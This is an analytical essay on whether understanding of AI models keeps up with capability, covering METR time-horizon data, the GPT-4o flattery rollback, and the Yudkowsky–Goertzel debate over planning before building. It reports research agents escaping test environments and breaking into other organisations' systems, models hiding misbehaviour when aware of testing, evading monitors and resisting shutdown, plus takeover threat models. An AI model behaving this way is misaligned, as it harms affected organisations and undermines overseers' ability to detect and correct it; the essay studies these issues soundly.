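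Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Suppose the best models in three successive years score 100, 110 and 120. Progress looks steady, but it would be speeding up if the last ten points made the model useful for far more work than the ten before, and slowing down if they added little. METR's scale does have a real unit, the hour, but a task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard.

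This objection applies to the most striking recent claim about speed. METR examined internal data at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main measurement, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

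According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considers that number very uncertain. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the faster pace.

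Naam thinks AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Using data OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward because some of the tasks may have been ambiguous or impossible. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and they may take up to ten times as long as an insider. Accounting for this could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold, which is still large.

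Capability has grown quickly on well-defined tasks, and probably faster since 2024 than before. The rate of growth on messy work is much less clear.

### What could measure understanding

Effort is the easiest thing to count. *If Anyone Builds It* guesses that, in early 2025, interpretability had about 0.1% as many people as the work of making AI more capable, and 0.01% as much funding. If both guesses are right, interpretability had about a tenth as much funding per person. That is plausible, because training large models takes a great deal of expensive hardware, but neither guess comes from a count.

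Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates, without explaining how, that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff work on the practical approach that Google DeepMind's team adopted. If those people made up the whole field and the 0.1% guess were right, 30,000 to 60,000 people would be working on capability. The field is larger than that, so either more people work on capability or the 0.1% is too low. These estimates are too rough to show whether the field is catching up, only that it is small.

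Even an exact count would measure only what goes into research. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then decided that other work was more useful. The year would have looked productive to someone counting salaries or papers, and in a way it was, because the team learned that a popular method had serious limits. But the number of papers could have been the same if the team had found a method that worked.

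A better measure would be the share of a model's behaviour that researchers can explain. Published figures include Amodei's estimate that researchers had found 30 million of perhaps a billion concepts. Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for a quarter of prompts. *If Anyone Builds It* says interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had, though this figure was not calculated, as the book acknowledges.

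These shares measure different things: features found (3%), prompts partly explained (25%), and closeness to complete knowledge (under 0.1%). To track a trend with any of them, researchers would have to repeat the same measurement on each new model and decide how to count behaviours. Someone who treats "adds numbers" as one behaviour will get a different share from someone who counts every kind of sum.

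Measuring how old models are when researchers publish explanations of them avoids some of these problems. Claude 3.5 Haiku had been out for about five months when Lindsey and colleagues published their study of it in March 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been out for more than nine months when Anthropic published its work on the Jacobian lens in July 2026. Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two hours, and by then METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By this measure, published understanding fell further behind. But these are only two studies from one company, and Anthropic's researchers had examined the inside of Sonnet 4.5 before its release, so the delay in publishing doesn't necessarily mean that their understanding was equally delayed.

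Predictions are harder to fake, provided people make them before the result is known. A team could list a hundred things a new model might do, give each a probability, and score itself after training with the Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the model shows the behavior in question and 0 if it doesn't. A team that predicted 50% every time would score 0.25, and perfect predictions would score 0. The team should also beat a simple forecast that the new model will behave like the last one. Otherwise its score could come from knowing the trend, without any deeper knowledge of the model.

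Forecasters have recently done poorly even at predicting trends. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The time horizon of a working week reported in November is close to her 40-hour figure, although METR had changed the tasks by then. Other forecasts have been too high. Naam calculates that the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real research tasks AI could do by more than a hundredfold. People who expected rapid progress on benchmarks have done well, but they have been less successful at predicting what AI would do at work.

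For safety, the most relevant measure is probably the share of serious flaws that developers find before release. This is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many flaws there are. Ecologists have the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution could help. Suppose two teams test a model independently. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, and $m$ of these are the same, the total is roughly

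$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 of those are the same, the model has about 30 flaws. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to find, because both teams will miss them.

Testing catches some problems. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI noticed that it resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and changed which requests it refuses. But Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also quotes the company's finding that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, so tests may find fewer flaws even if the model doesn't have fewer. Mowshowitz concludes that similar test scores from one model to the next mean developers are losing ground. That may be true, but the scores alone can't show it, because a model that had improved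 could also get similar scores.

### What testing missed in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon noticed that it flattered them excessively. It praised terrible business ideas and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published a longer account of the mistake in May.

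OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically report flattery, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company released the update because the evaluation and trial results were good, and later called that the wrong decision.

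OpenAI attributed the flattery to changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and the company thought the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 0.6. With a weight of $w$ on the thumbs reward, the totals are

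$$R_{\text{honest}} = 1.0 + 0.2w \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.8 + 0.6w$$

Training favours honesty when the weight $w$ is below 0.5 and flattery when it is above 0.5. A developer could raise $w$ gradually and see little change until it passes 0.5, when the preferred answer flips.

The trial with users was unlikely to detect flattery because it measured whether people liked the answers, which is close to what the new reward already measured. Adding more users would have made the result more precise, but the trial would have been no more likely to detect flattery.

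OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It identified the change in training that had probably caused the behaviour, but nothing inside the model. This was still enough to suggest a remedy. OpenAI said it would test for flattery before releases and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when other results were good.

The scientific knowledge needed to foresee the problem already existed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had shown that people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI's own guidelines instructed its models not to flatter. But no test put this knowledge to use. More research on how models work internally might have helped, but a few hundred questions designed to elicit flattery would probably have been enough.

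### What outsiders can check

The GPT-4o update was unusual because millions of people could see the flaw for themselves. Many of the most important findings now concern models that nobody outside the company that developed them can use. *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science* by Thorsten Holz, discusses recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but says outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

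That claim is slightly too strong for one of the cases. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Hugging Face knew about the break-in but couldn't tell why the agents had done it, which is what matters for understanding them.

Inviting outside experts solves only part of the problem. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying its speed, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw unreleased benchmark results and records of computing use, and interviewed about 15 staff. In return, Anthropic could remove anything it liked from the public version. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said this evidence was proprietary and could have helped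 competitors speed up their research.

His reason may well be sincere, and publishing ways to speed up AI research could do harm. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. Naam thinks the redactions were irresponsible and contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI and Google, which have started to publish how often their AI succeeds at real internal tasks.

This makes it harder to say whether understanding is keeping up, because the answer could differ inside and outside the companies. A developer's own researchers can study a new model months before anyone else. If they learn something important and keep it secret, the company understands its model better but regulators and independent scientists don't. Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* argues that the capacity to check AI systems is growing more slowly than their capabilities, and recommends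 that an American government centre publish standard testing tools that anyone can use.

### Amodei's race

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

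If both dates are right, the powerful systems will arrive at least two years before the tools to examine them. Amodei suggested that limits on chip exports to China might give democratic countries a lead of one or two years and that they could use part of it for interpretability, but even all of that lead might not be enough. However, "as soon as" marks the early end of a range, so his dates don't imply that the tools will be late.

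One way to see how much could change in that time is to count doublings. Five years contain 15 periods of four months, and ten years contain 30. When Amodei was writing, the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. After 15 doublings, this would be

$$110 \text{ minutes} \times 2^{15} \approx 60{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

which is about 30 years of full-time work by one person. The table repeats the calculation for slower and faster doubling times, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

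| Doubling time | Doublings in 5 years | Horizon after 5 years | Doublings in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8.6 | 4 months of work | 17 |
| 4 months | 15 | 30 years of work | 30 |
| 89 days | 20.5 | 1,400 years of work | 41 |

None of these numbers is a forecast. METR has calculated all three doubling times, or something close to them, from real data, yet extrapolating them over five years gives horizons that differ by a factor of about 4,000. Nobody could time a person on a 30-year task, so the measurement would lose its meaning long before horizons reached that length. A shortage of money, chips or electricity might also slow growth, or AI might speed it up by doing more of the research. The horizon doesn't measure how hard a model is to understand. A model with twice the horizon might need twice as much explaining, or hardly any more if it uses the same mechanisms more reliably.

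The calculation is more useful as a warning that Amodei's bet covers "even very advanced AI". To win it by 2030, he would need a tool that can diagnose the models of that year, which could be enormously more capable than today's.

Amodei also announced a nearer goal, which was for Anthropic to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This fits oddly with his bet, since 2027 comes well before 2030. Perhaps he meant that the tools would work on most problems in ordinary models first, and on very advanced AI later. In stating the goal, he didn't say how many problems would count as "most" or how anyone would know the total.

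As of November 2026, Anthropic still has time to reach the goal, but the signs are mixed. Its researchers have used steering to expose misbehaviour that ordinary tests missed, and the Jacobian lens has revealed concepts that models didn't mention. These methods are better than anything available in April 2025, but they have worked on particular problems, often ones that researchers had planted or already suspected. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would require new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*). He doesn't seem to expect to reach the goal with the tools he has.

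### Whether AI can study AI

Amodei's bet assumed that interpretability would continue on its current path. AI could change that path by doing some of the research, and it already does the routine parts. Nobody could read all the texts that activate 30 million features, so Anthropic has an AI system label them. Transluce likewise trained a model to write the summaries used in its explanation of the 9.11 mistake.

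These jobs are large but simple. Designing a good test is closer to what human researchers do, and METR included it in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR chose these tasks because they require judgement. Developers find judgement hard to train because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a research question is worth asking.

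If this pattern holds, writing and running experiments will be easier to automate than interpreting the results. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

Even much better agents would leave people with the job of checking the results. The effect on speed follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction $c$ of the work is checking that people must do at their usual pace, and AI does the rest $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

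$$S = \frac{1}{c + \dfrac{1 - c}{s}}$$

If people spend a quarter of an interpretability project's time on checking, and AI makes the rest ten times faster, the whole project goes about three times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project could go at most four times faster.

Now suppose that checking takes only 5% of a capability project, because the developer can run a benchmark to see whether the score went up. The same AI speeds this project up almost sevenfold. These percentages are invented, but the difference between them is realistic, so AI could help both kinds of research and still widen the gap between them.

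Having AI do the checking as well would remove the limit, but someone would then have to know that the checker is reliable. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much evidence to read that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents", Axios reports. If a checker's mistakes are random, they might only waste time. The danger is greater if the checker comes from the same family as the model it is checking and makes the same mistakes, or if its own goals lead it to hide them.

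Some results are much easier to check than others. A computer can verify a proof written in a formal language, however the proof was found. Parts of interpretability come close to this. A researcher can test an AI-generated claim that a certain feature makes a model output "Austin" by suppressing the feature, and by predicting the effect on new questions before running them. Nobody has an equivalent test for the claim that a model has no dangerous tendencies. AI will therefore probably speed up explanations of particular mechanisms well before it can help much with overall judgements of safety.

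Anthropic's experience suggests that capability has benefited first from AI assistance. Its researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and in informal polls some estimated that it let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, and its own estimate for the company as a whole was only about a twofold speedup. METR didn't measure whether interpretability research at Anthropic had sped up by a similar amount. Without that figure, nobody can say whether AI has so far narrowed or widened the gap between capability and understanding. Developers have some control over this, because they decide how to divide their AI systems' time between building the next model and examining the current one.

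## Whether researchers should have a plan before they build

Developers could go further than shifting effort from the next model to the current one, and refuse to build the next model until they know how to make it safe. People who hold this plan-first position think nobody should build advanced AI without a sound plan for making it safe. Supporters of learning by building think researchers can only get the knowledge for such a plan by building and studying real systems. Most people on both sides accept that very capable AI could be catastrophic. They disagree about how much researchers can work out in advance, and about whether anyone would have the chance to correct a serious mistake.

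### How the plan-first position changed

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of planning first, but he did not at first want anyone to wait. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how to design "Friendly AI", meaning AI that makes plans in the real world and reliably benefits people. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit he co-founded, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wanted methods that would keep working when the AI became far cleverer than its makers, which ruled out any that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs.

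He thought developers needed a theory of safety, but he opposed both regulation and "relinquishment", an agreement not to build the technology at all. He expected regulators to enforce rules that sounded plausible but wouldn't work, and to hold back the development of better theories. Relinquishment seemed impossible to him, because some countries or groups would ignore it while computing power kept growing. More computing power makes AI easier to build, because brute force can replace insight, but doesn't make it easier to give an AI good goals. The longer people waited, the less skill it would take to build a dangerous AI, until a lone hacker could do it. He concluded that it would be best to build Friendly AI soon after AI became feasible. He also expected the safety work to take at most a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the project.

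The institute later became much stricter, and by 2010 its own researchers had stopped trying to build practical systems. That year Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had been its director of research, named its view the "Scary Idea" in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The idea is that if people move towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's) without a provably safe design, they will very probably cause human extinction.

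Yudkowsky then lost hope that a plan would arrive in time. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, which said that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". The next year he wrote an article for *Time*, excerpted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He pointed out that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first proposals to the systems of the day, and thought that making superhuman AI safe, which he had once expected to be a small part of one project, could take at least half as long.

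In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI had come to think that the public was tired of cautious messages and might respond to a blunt one. The book's thesis, which the blogger segyges quotes in *Counting Arguments and AI*, is that everyone will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, with techniques like today's and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". Taken literally, this leaves open whether people could build superintelligence safely once they understand AI much better.

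### Why there may be only one try

Plan-first writers often say that humanity gets one try at superintelligence. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky argues that researchers can still learn from weaker systems, though critics sometimes take the claim to deny this. He says they can run as many experiments as they like on AI that couldn't kill everyone. But what they learn has to work the first time they rely on it with an AI that could, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again.

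His examples come from engineering, war and business. In 1993 NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve during 11 months of weightlessness, collected in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew all the relevant physics, but tests on Earth could not reproduce those 11 months. Another Mars probe, Viking 1, could receive new software by radio, which gave its engineers a way to fix mistakes. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they could not send a correction.

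Yudkowsky agrees with people who point out that AI developers make many small, recoverable mistakes, but he argues that this doesn't mean the whole project can recover from any mistake. He compares it to a shoe company, which can make many attempts at a good shoe but usually gets one attempt at surviving as a business.

Testing AI is also difficult because a test is only safe if the AI can't do serious harm during it, and an AI that reasons well may know that. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. An honest person will pay you back, but so will a thief who is waiting for the billion. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes the same gap between failures that people can learn from and failure that "kills the observer". The commenter adds that gradual progress doesn't close this gap,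 because lessons learned before AI becomes dangerous still have to hold afterward.

These examples are good evidence that careful engineers miss things, but not of how often AI developers would. Yudkowsky grants that the loss of Mars Observer was final only for that mission. NASA could build other probes, and Viking 1 had already worked on Mars for six years. A commenter on his essay thought the real disagreement was quantitative. Both sides can accept that there will be a first critical try and that earlier experiments will help with it. They still need to settle how much of the knowledge transfers, which can't be determined for AI from examples of space probes.

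It may also be possible to postpone the critical try. Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, distinguishes between a single AI that could take over alone and several AIs that could take over if they cooperated. People could avoid the danger from a single AI by keeping everyone else strong enough to resist it. Cooperation between AIs is harder to guard against, since people would probably be relying on some of those AIs for protection. People could still delay the danger by depending less on AIs or by making it hard for the AIs to coordinate.

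Yudkowsky replies that a scheme of this sort must itself work, and that if it fails badly there is still no second attempt. I think this is right but incomplete.

But a scheme that holds for ten years also gives researchers ten more years of systems to study, so it can improve the eventual attempt's chance of success even if it can't make that attempt unnecessary.

### What would count as a plan

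In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky describes a standard that comes from engineering. When NASA starts work on a probe, established science already implies that the design should work if nothing surprising happens, and most of the effort goes into dealing with surprises. If someone asked the same engineers for a contagious virus that stops ageing, they would refuse, because there is no science of what a working one would look like. He thinks superintelligence is in the same position as the virus. He says he never proposed proving mathematically that an AI is safe before anyone runs it, as people sometimes accuse him of wanting, and that mathematics can't do this.

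Soares argues that such a plan would be hard to get even if people agreed to wait for one, partly because research into how AI works also helps people make it more capable. Someone who understands how a model works internally will see where it is inefficient as well as what is wrong with its goals, and Soares expects the gains in capability to come first. So far, the theory of training has also led to gains in capability first.

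Officials would also struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one. One company might report that its AI rarely says anything offensive, another that it found no deception in its tests, and a third that its AIs will report each other's misbehavior. Without a mature science, a regulator can't rank these claims. Soares suggests that a team could offer better evidence by writing, by hand, a program that does something only trained networks can do today, or by predicting a model's strange errors before anyone had seen them. If several teams could do this, officials could listen to their consensus. Researchers have come close to this for small networks that do modular addition, but not for a whole language model.

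Even a good theory might fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics predicted the motions of the planets with only small errors, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, but a spacecraft sent at close to the speed of light using his equations would miss its target. Soares worries that a theory of AI minds could likewise fit every laboratory result and then break down when an AI really had the chance to seize power. He suggests reducing this risk by asking as little as possible of the first powerful systems, since an imperfect theory may be good enough for modest tasks, as Newton's mechanics is for putting a satellite in orbit.

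Soares would rather people stop building AI than pause until a plan is ready. He would have them look for another route to a better future, such as running copies of human minds on computers. If nobody can trust a theory until it has passed a test too dangerous to run, no plan will ever be good enough, and asking for one amounts to asking people not to build.

### The case for learning by building

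When Goertzel wrote his IEET essay, he couldn't find a clear statement of the argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together himself. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon stop respecting them. Once an AI is clever enough, it will probably improve itself very quickly (a "hard takeoff"), and nobody will be able to stop it. Unless the AI started with a provably friendly design, it will probably not respect people's right to exist after the takeoff.

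Goertzel found the claim about random minds plausible and doubted the rest. Human values have changed a great deal over history, which suggested to him that they are fairly robust. He accepted that a hard takeoff could happen, but expected AI to gradually reach the level needed for one, after it had very obviously matched a highly intelligent human.

The claim about random minds also has problems, because developers don't pick minds at random. segyges objects that similar reasoning would seem to rule out a phone's autocorrect, which also has to find a good answer among a huge number of bad ones. This objection works against an argument that only counts possibilities, but it works less well against Soares, who says that training gives an AI goals that merely correlate with what its developers reward. In the same way, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, and they ended up liking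 ice cream.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would apply to an idealised computer, whereas a real one obeys physical laws that scientists may revise. Nobody knows how to turn "safe" or "friendly" into a precise mathematical goal. He suspected that any AI with realistic computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

He proposed building modest systems first, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would study their ethics as well as their intelligence and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to build superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. This is closer to planning first than his criticism suggests, since the theory comes before the most dangerous step. But he didn't say what result should lead to a pause, or who would have the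 authority to impose one.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) tried to improve the odds that AGI would be friendly, because they thought no guarantee was possible. They suggested teaching AIs ethics through experience, keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow with people closely involved, and creating communities of AIs that could correct a member that went wrong. They admitted that such a community would offer no protection if one member suddenly became far more powerful than the others.

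Goertzel and Pitt also wanted software and ethical theory to advance together, and thought starting early would best keep the pace manageable. They reasoned that the same ideas would produce slower progress on the computers of 2012 than on those of 2022, leaving more time to think. Yudkowsky had used much the same argument about computing power in 2001. Their argument depended on practical work being "in no danger of outpacing" the theory. This is hard to defend now that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every few months, though it was reasonable in 2012. They had also hoped to get ahead of people who would build AGI by brute force, but today's frontier models owe much of their ability to enormous amounts of computing. Their argument for starting early therefore no longer applies, but this doesn't weaken their argument for developing theory alongside real systems.

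In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel repeated his complaint about the missing argument. When he asked for it, people told him to read Yudkowsky's blog. A member of the institute's staff had promised him a rigorous version but never sent it. He suspected that anyone who tried to write it out would find huge holes in it. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, agreed that clear write-ups were lacking and said he was producing them as fast as he could. They agreed on more than their tone suggests, including that AGI was likely this century and could be an existential risk. The 2025 book finally gave the argument at length, although Kraus still thinks it depends on three unsettled questions.

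By 2023 Anthropic, a major developer, had adopted a version of learning by building that took the danger more seriously than Goertzel had. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* acknowledges that nobody knows how to train very powerful AI to be "robustly helpful, honest, and harmless", and that the results could be catastrophic. The company accepted that there was no plan and hoped to find one through experiments. It was most optimistic about an "empirically-driven approach" that pursued several lines of research at once.

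Experiments on capable models reveal things that experiments on toy systems can't. For example, researchers can't study evaluation awareness in a model too weak to recognise that it is being tested. But a company that builds a more capable model to study it also advances the state of the art, which leaves everyone less time to learn from the previous model.

### Whether a theory could arrive first

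In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala raised a more practical objection. As they understood it, the Singularity Institute meant to develop a perfect theory of safe AI and then build the AI before anyone else did. They argued that the institute was almost alone in working on the theory but had no lead in building AI, so a team willing to use imperfect methods would finish first. They wanted the institute to work on safety measures for the messy systems that other people were going to build.

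They said that if the theory had only a 10% chance of delivering complete safety, they would prefer an approach with a 40% chance of delivering 40% safety. If we read "40% safety" as a 40% chance of a good outcome, the theory gives a 10% chance of a good outcome and the imperfect approach gives 16% ($0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$). The figures were illustrative, but they show why someone who cared only about safety might still choose the less ambitious approach.

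Yudkowsky replied that the imperfect approach really had almost no chance of working. Suppose an AI rewrites itself $n$ times, and each rewrite has an independent chance $p$ of corrupting its goals. The chance of at least one corruption is

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np}$$

If $p$ is one in a million, the chance of failure is 0.1% after a thousand rewrites, 63% after a million, and practically 100% after a billion. An approach could look very safe in early trials and still be almost certain to fail eventually. He thought people who were content with a 40% chance would never examine the problem closely enough to notice this.

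The calculation is a good reason to work through the details of a safety method, but its result depends on assuming that nobody detects and repairs a corrupted goal and that the risk per rewrite never falls. People in the same discussion argued about whether several weak safeguards could add up to a strong one. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all three fail together once in a thousand times. But three safeguards are hardly better than one if a clever AI can find a single trick that defeats them all.

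A commenter who had worked in cryptography sided with Yudkowsky and said no professional in that field would promise perfect security. The commenter also recalled a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false after a student tried to implement it. This example supports rigour, but it also supports building things, since trying to implement the theorem exposed the error.

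Fox and Sotala were right that other people would build very capable general systems before anyone had a finished theory of how to make them safe, and nobody has one yet. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that those systems are not yet the kind he was worried about.

### When trial and error is safe

People can learn safely by trial and error when they notice failures soon enough to act, survive them, and can apply the lessons to later systems. Current AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

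Developers and users notice failures that show up in ordinary use, such as GPT-4o's flattery, but failures that a model has some ability to hide are harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked perfectly behaved in Anthropic's tests until researchers made it less aware of being tested, and GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. OpenAI also learned late that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

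Society has survived every AI failure so far, and most of them did limited damage. This is reassuring about systems like today's, but less so about much more capable ones, because people can only record the failures they survive. Developers can make failures more survivable by limiting what an AI can access, though this makes the AI somewhat less useful.

Some problems with AI systems also come to light sooner than others. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, whereas explaining how a model works can take many months. A quick withdrawal is enough for many purposes. It would not be enough if a model behaved well only while it had little to gain from behaving badly, because the problem would then appear late.

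AI does worst on whether lessons from one model apply to another. A clearer instruction stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from resisting shutdown, but it didn't always work on some OpenAI coding models. After a single change of model at OpenAI, written reasoning became a less reliable way to monitor its AI. Some knowledge transfers, including the main findings about Claude's working memory, which Neel Nanda reproduced in another developer's model. But AI developers can't be sure that a lesson will apply to their next model, whereas steamboat engineers could apply what they learned from one boiler to hundreds of similar ones.

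Learning by building is a reasonable way to deal with visible, limited faults in systems like today's. It is much less reliable for faults that a model can hide or that appear only in more capable systems, and these are the faults that most worry writers who want a plan first.

### A small decision model

A developer who doubts that trial and error is safe enough might still decide to build, on the grounds that someone more careless will do it otherwise. A simple model shows when that reasoning works. Suppose that building now carries a risk of disaster $h$. Planning first would lower the risk to $h'$, but there is a probability $q$ that someone else builds in the meantime, at risk $k$. Planning first is safer when

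$$(1-q)h' + qk < h \quad\Rightarrow\quad q < \frac{h - h'}{k - h'}$$

The second form assumes that $k$ is larger than $h'$. With invented values of $h = 0.10$, $h' = 0.04$ and $k = 0.15$, planning first is safer if $q$ is below about 0.55. It lowers the total risk from 10% to 7.3% if $q$ is 0.3, but raises it to 12.8% if $q$ is 0.8. The table, which also uses invented values, shows how the threshold moves when the other inputs change.

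| Assumption | $h$ | $h'$ | $k$ | Plan first if $q$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Planning achieves little | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Rivals are far more careless | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Rivals are equally careful | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| All risks are ten times smaller | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.55 |

The threshold stays the same when all the risks shrink together, so two people can disagree about how dangerous AI is and still reach the same decision. The decision depends more on how the risks compare with each other. If rivals would be no more dangerous than the developer, planning first is safer unless someone else is certain to build. The argument that "someone else will do it anyway" therefore supports a developer's decision to build first only if the developer has good reason to think it is safer than its rivals.

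The main dispute is over $h'$, the risk that remains after planning. Goertzel thinks theory can't get far without systems to study, which puts $h'$ close to $h$. Plan-first writers think a mature science could lower $h'$ a lot, although Soares doubts anyone will produce one in time. The two sides also disagree about $k$. Yudkowsky thinks nobody using present methods could control a superintelligence, so a careful company would be about as dangerous as a careless one.

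The model can also represent a decision never to build, in which case the only risk is $qk$, from other people. Yudkowsky used an example of this kind in 2001 to warn against relinquishment. He compared a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, which comes to 85.5%, with the certainty of facing a 20% risk. Building was clearly safer in that example. But if building carefully also carried a 90% risk, never building would be slightly safer, even with a 95% chance that other people go ahead. This may be the simplest way to understand how Yudkowsky could oppose relinquishment in 2001 and later call for a halt. He could have become much less hopeful about building safely without becoming more hopeful about stopping other people.

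The model leaves out what people lose by waiting. Goertzel stressed that people die every day of diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. Once this loss is counted, the overall size of the danger affects the decision. With the starting values and $q$ at 0.3, planning first lowers the risk by 2.7 percentage points. If all the risks were ten times smaller, planning first would lower the risk by only 0.27 points, and a long delay in medical progress might matter more.

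It also treats building as a single event, but developers release one model after another. If five successive models each carried a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. Lessons from earlier models might reduce the risk from later ones, as learn-by-building advocates expect, but only to the extent that those lessons carry over.

The most important thing this debate overlooks may be the difference between experimenting on existing models and building more capable ones. Researchers can plan while they experiment on existing models, and Yudkowsky accepts that such experiments are informative. Researchers can explain only a small part of what current models do, so they still have much to learn from them. This weakens the claim that safety research needs more capable models right away, although some faults may not appear until such models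 exist.

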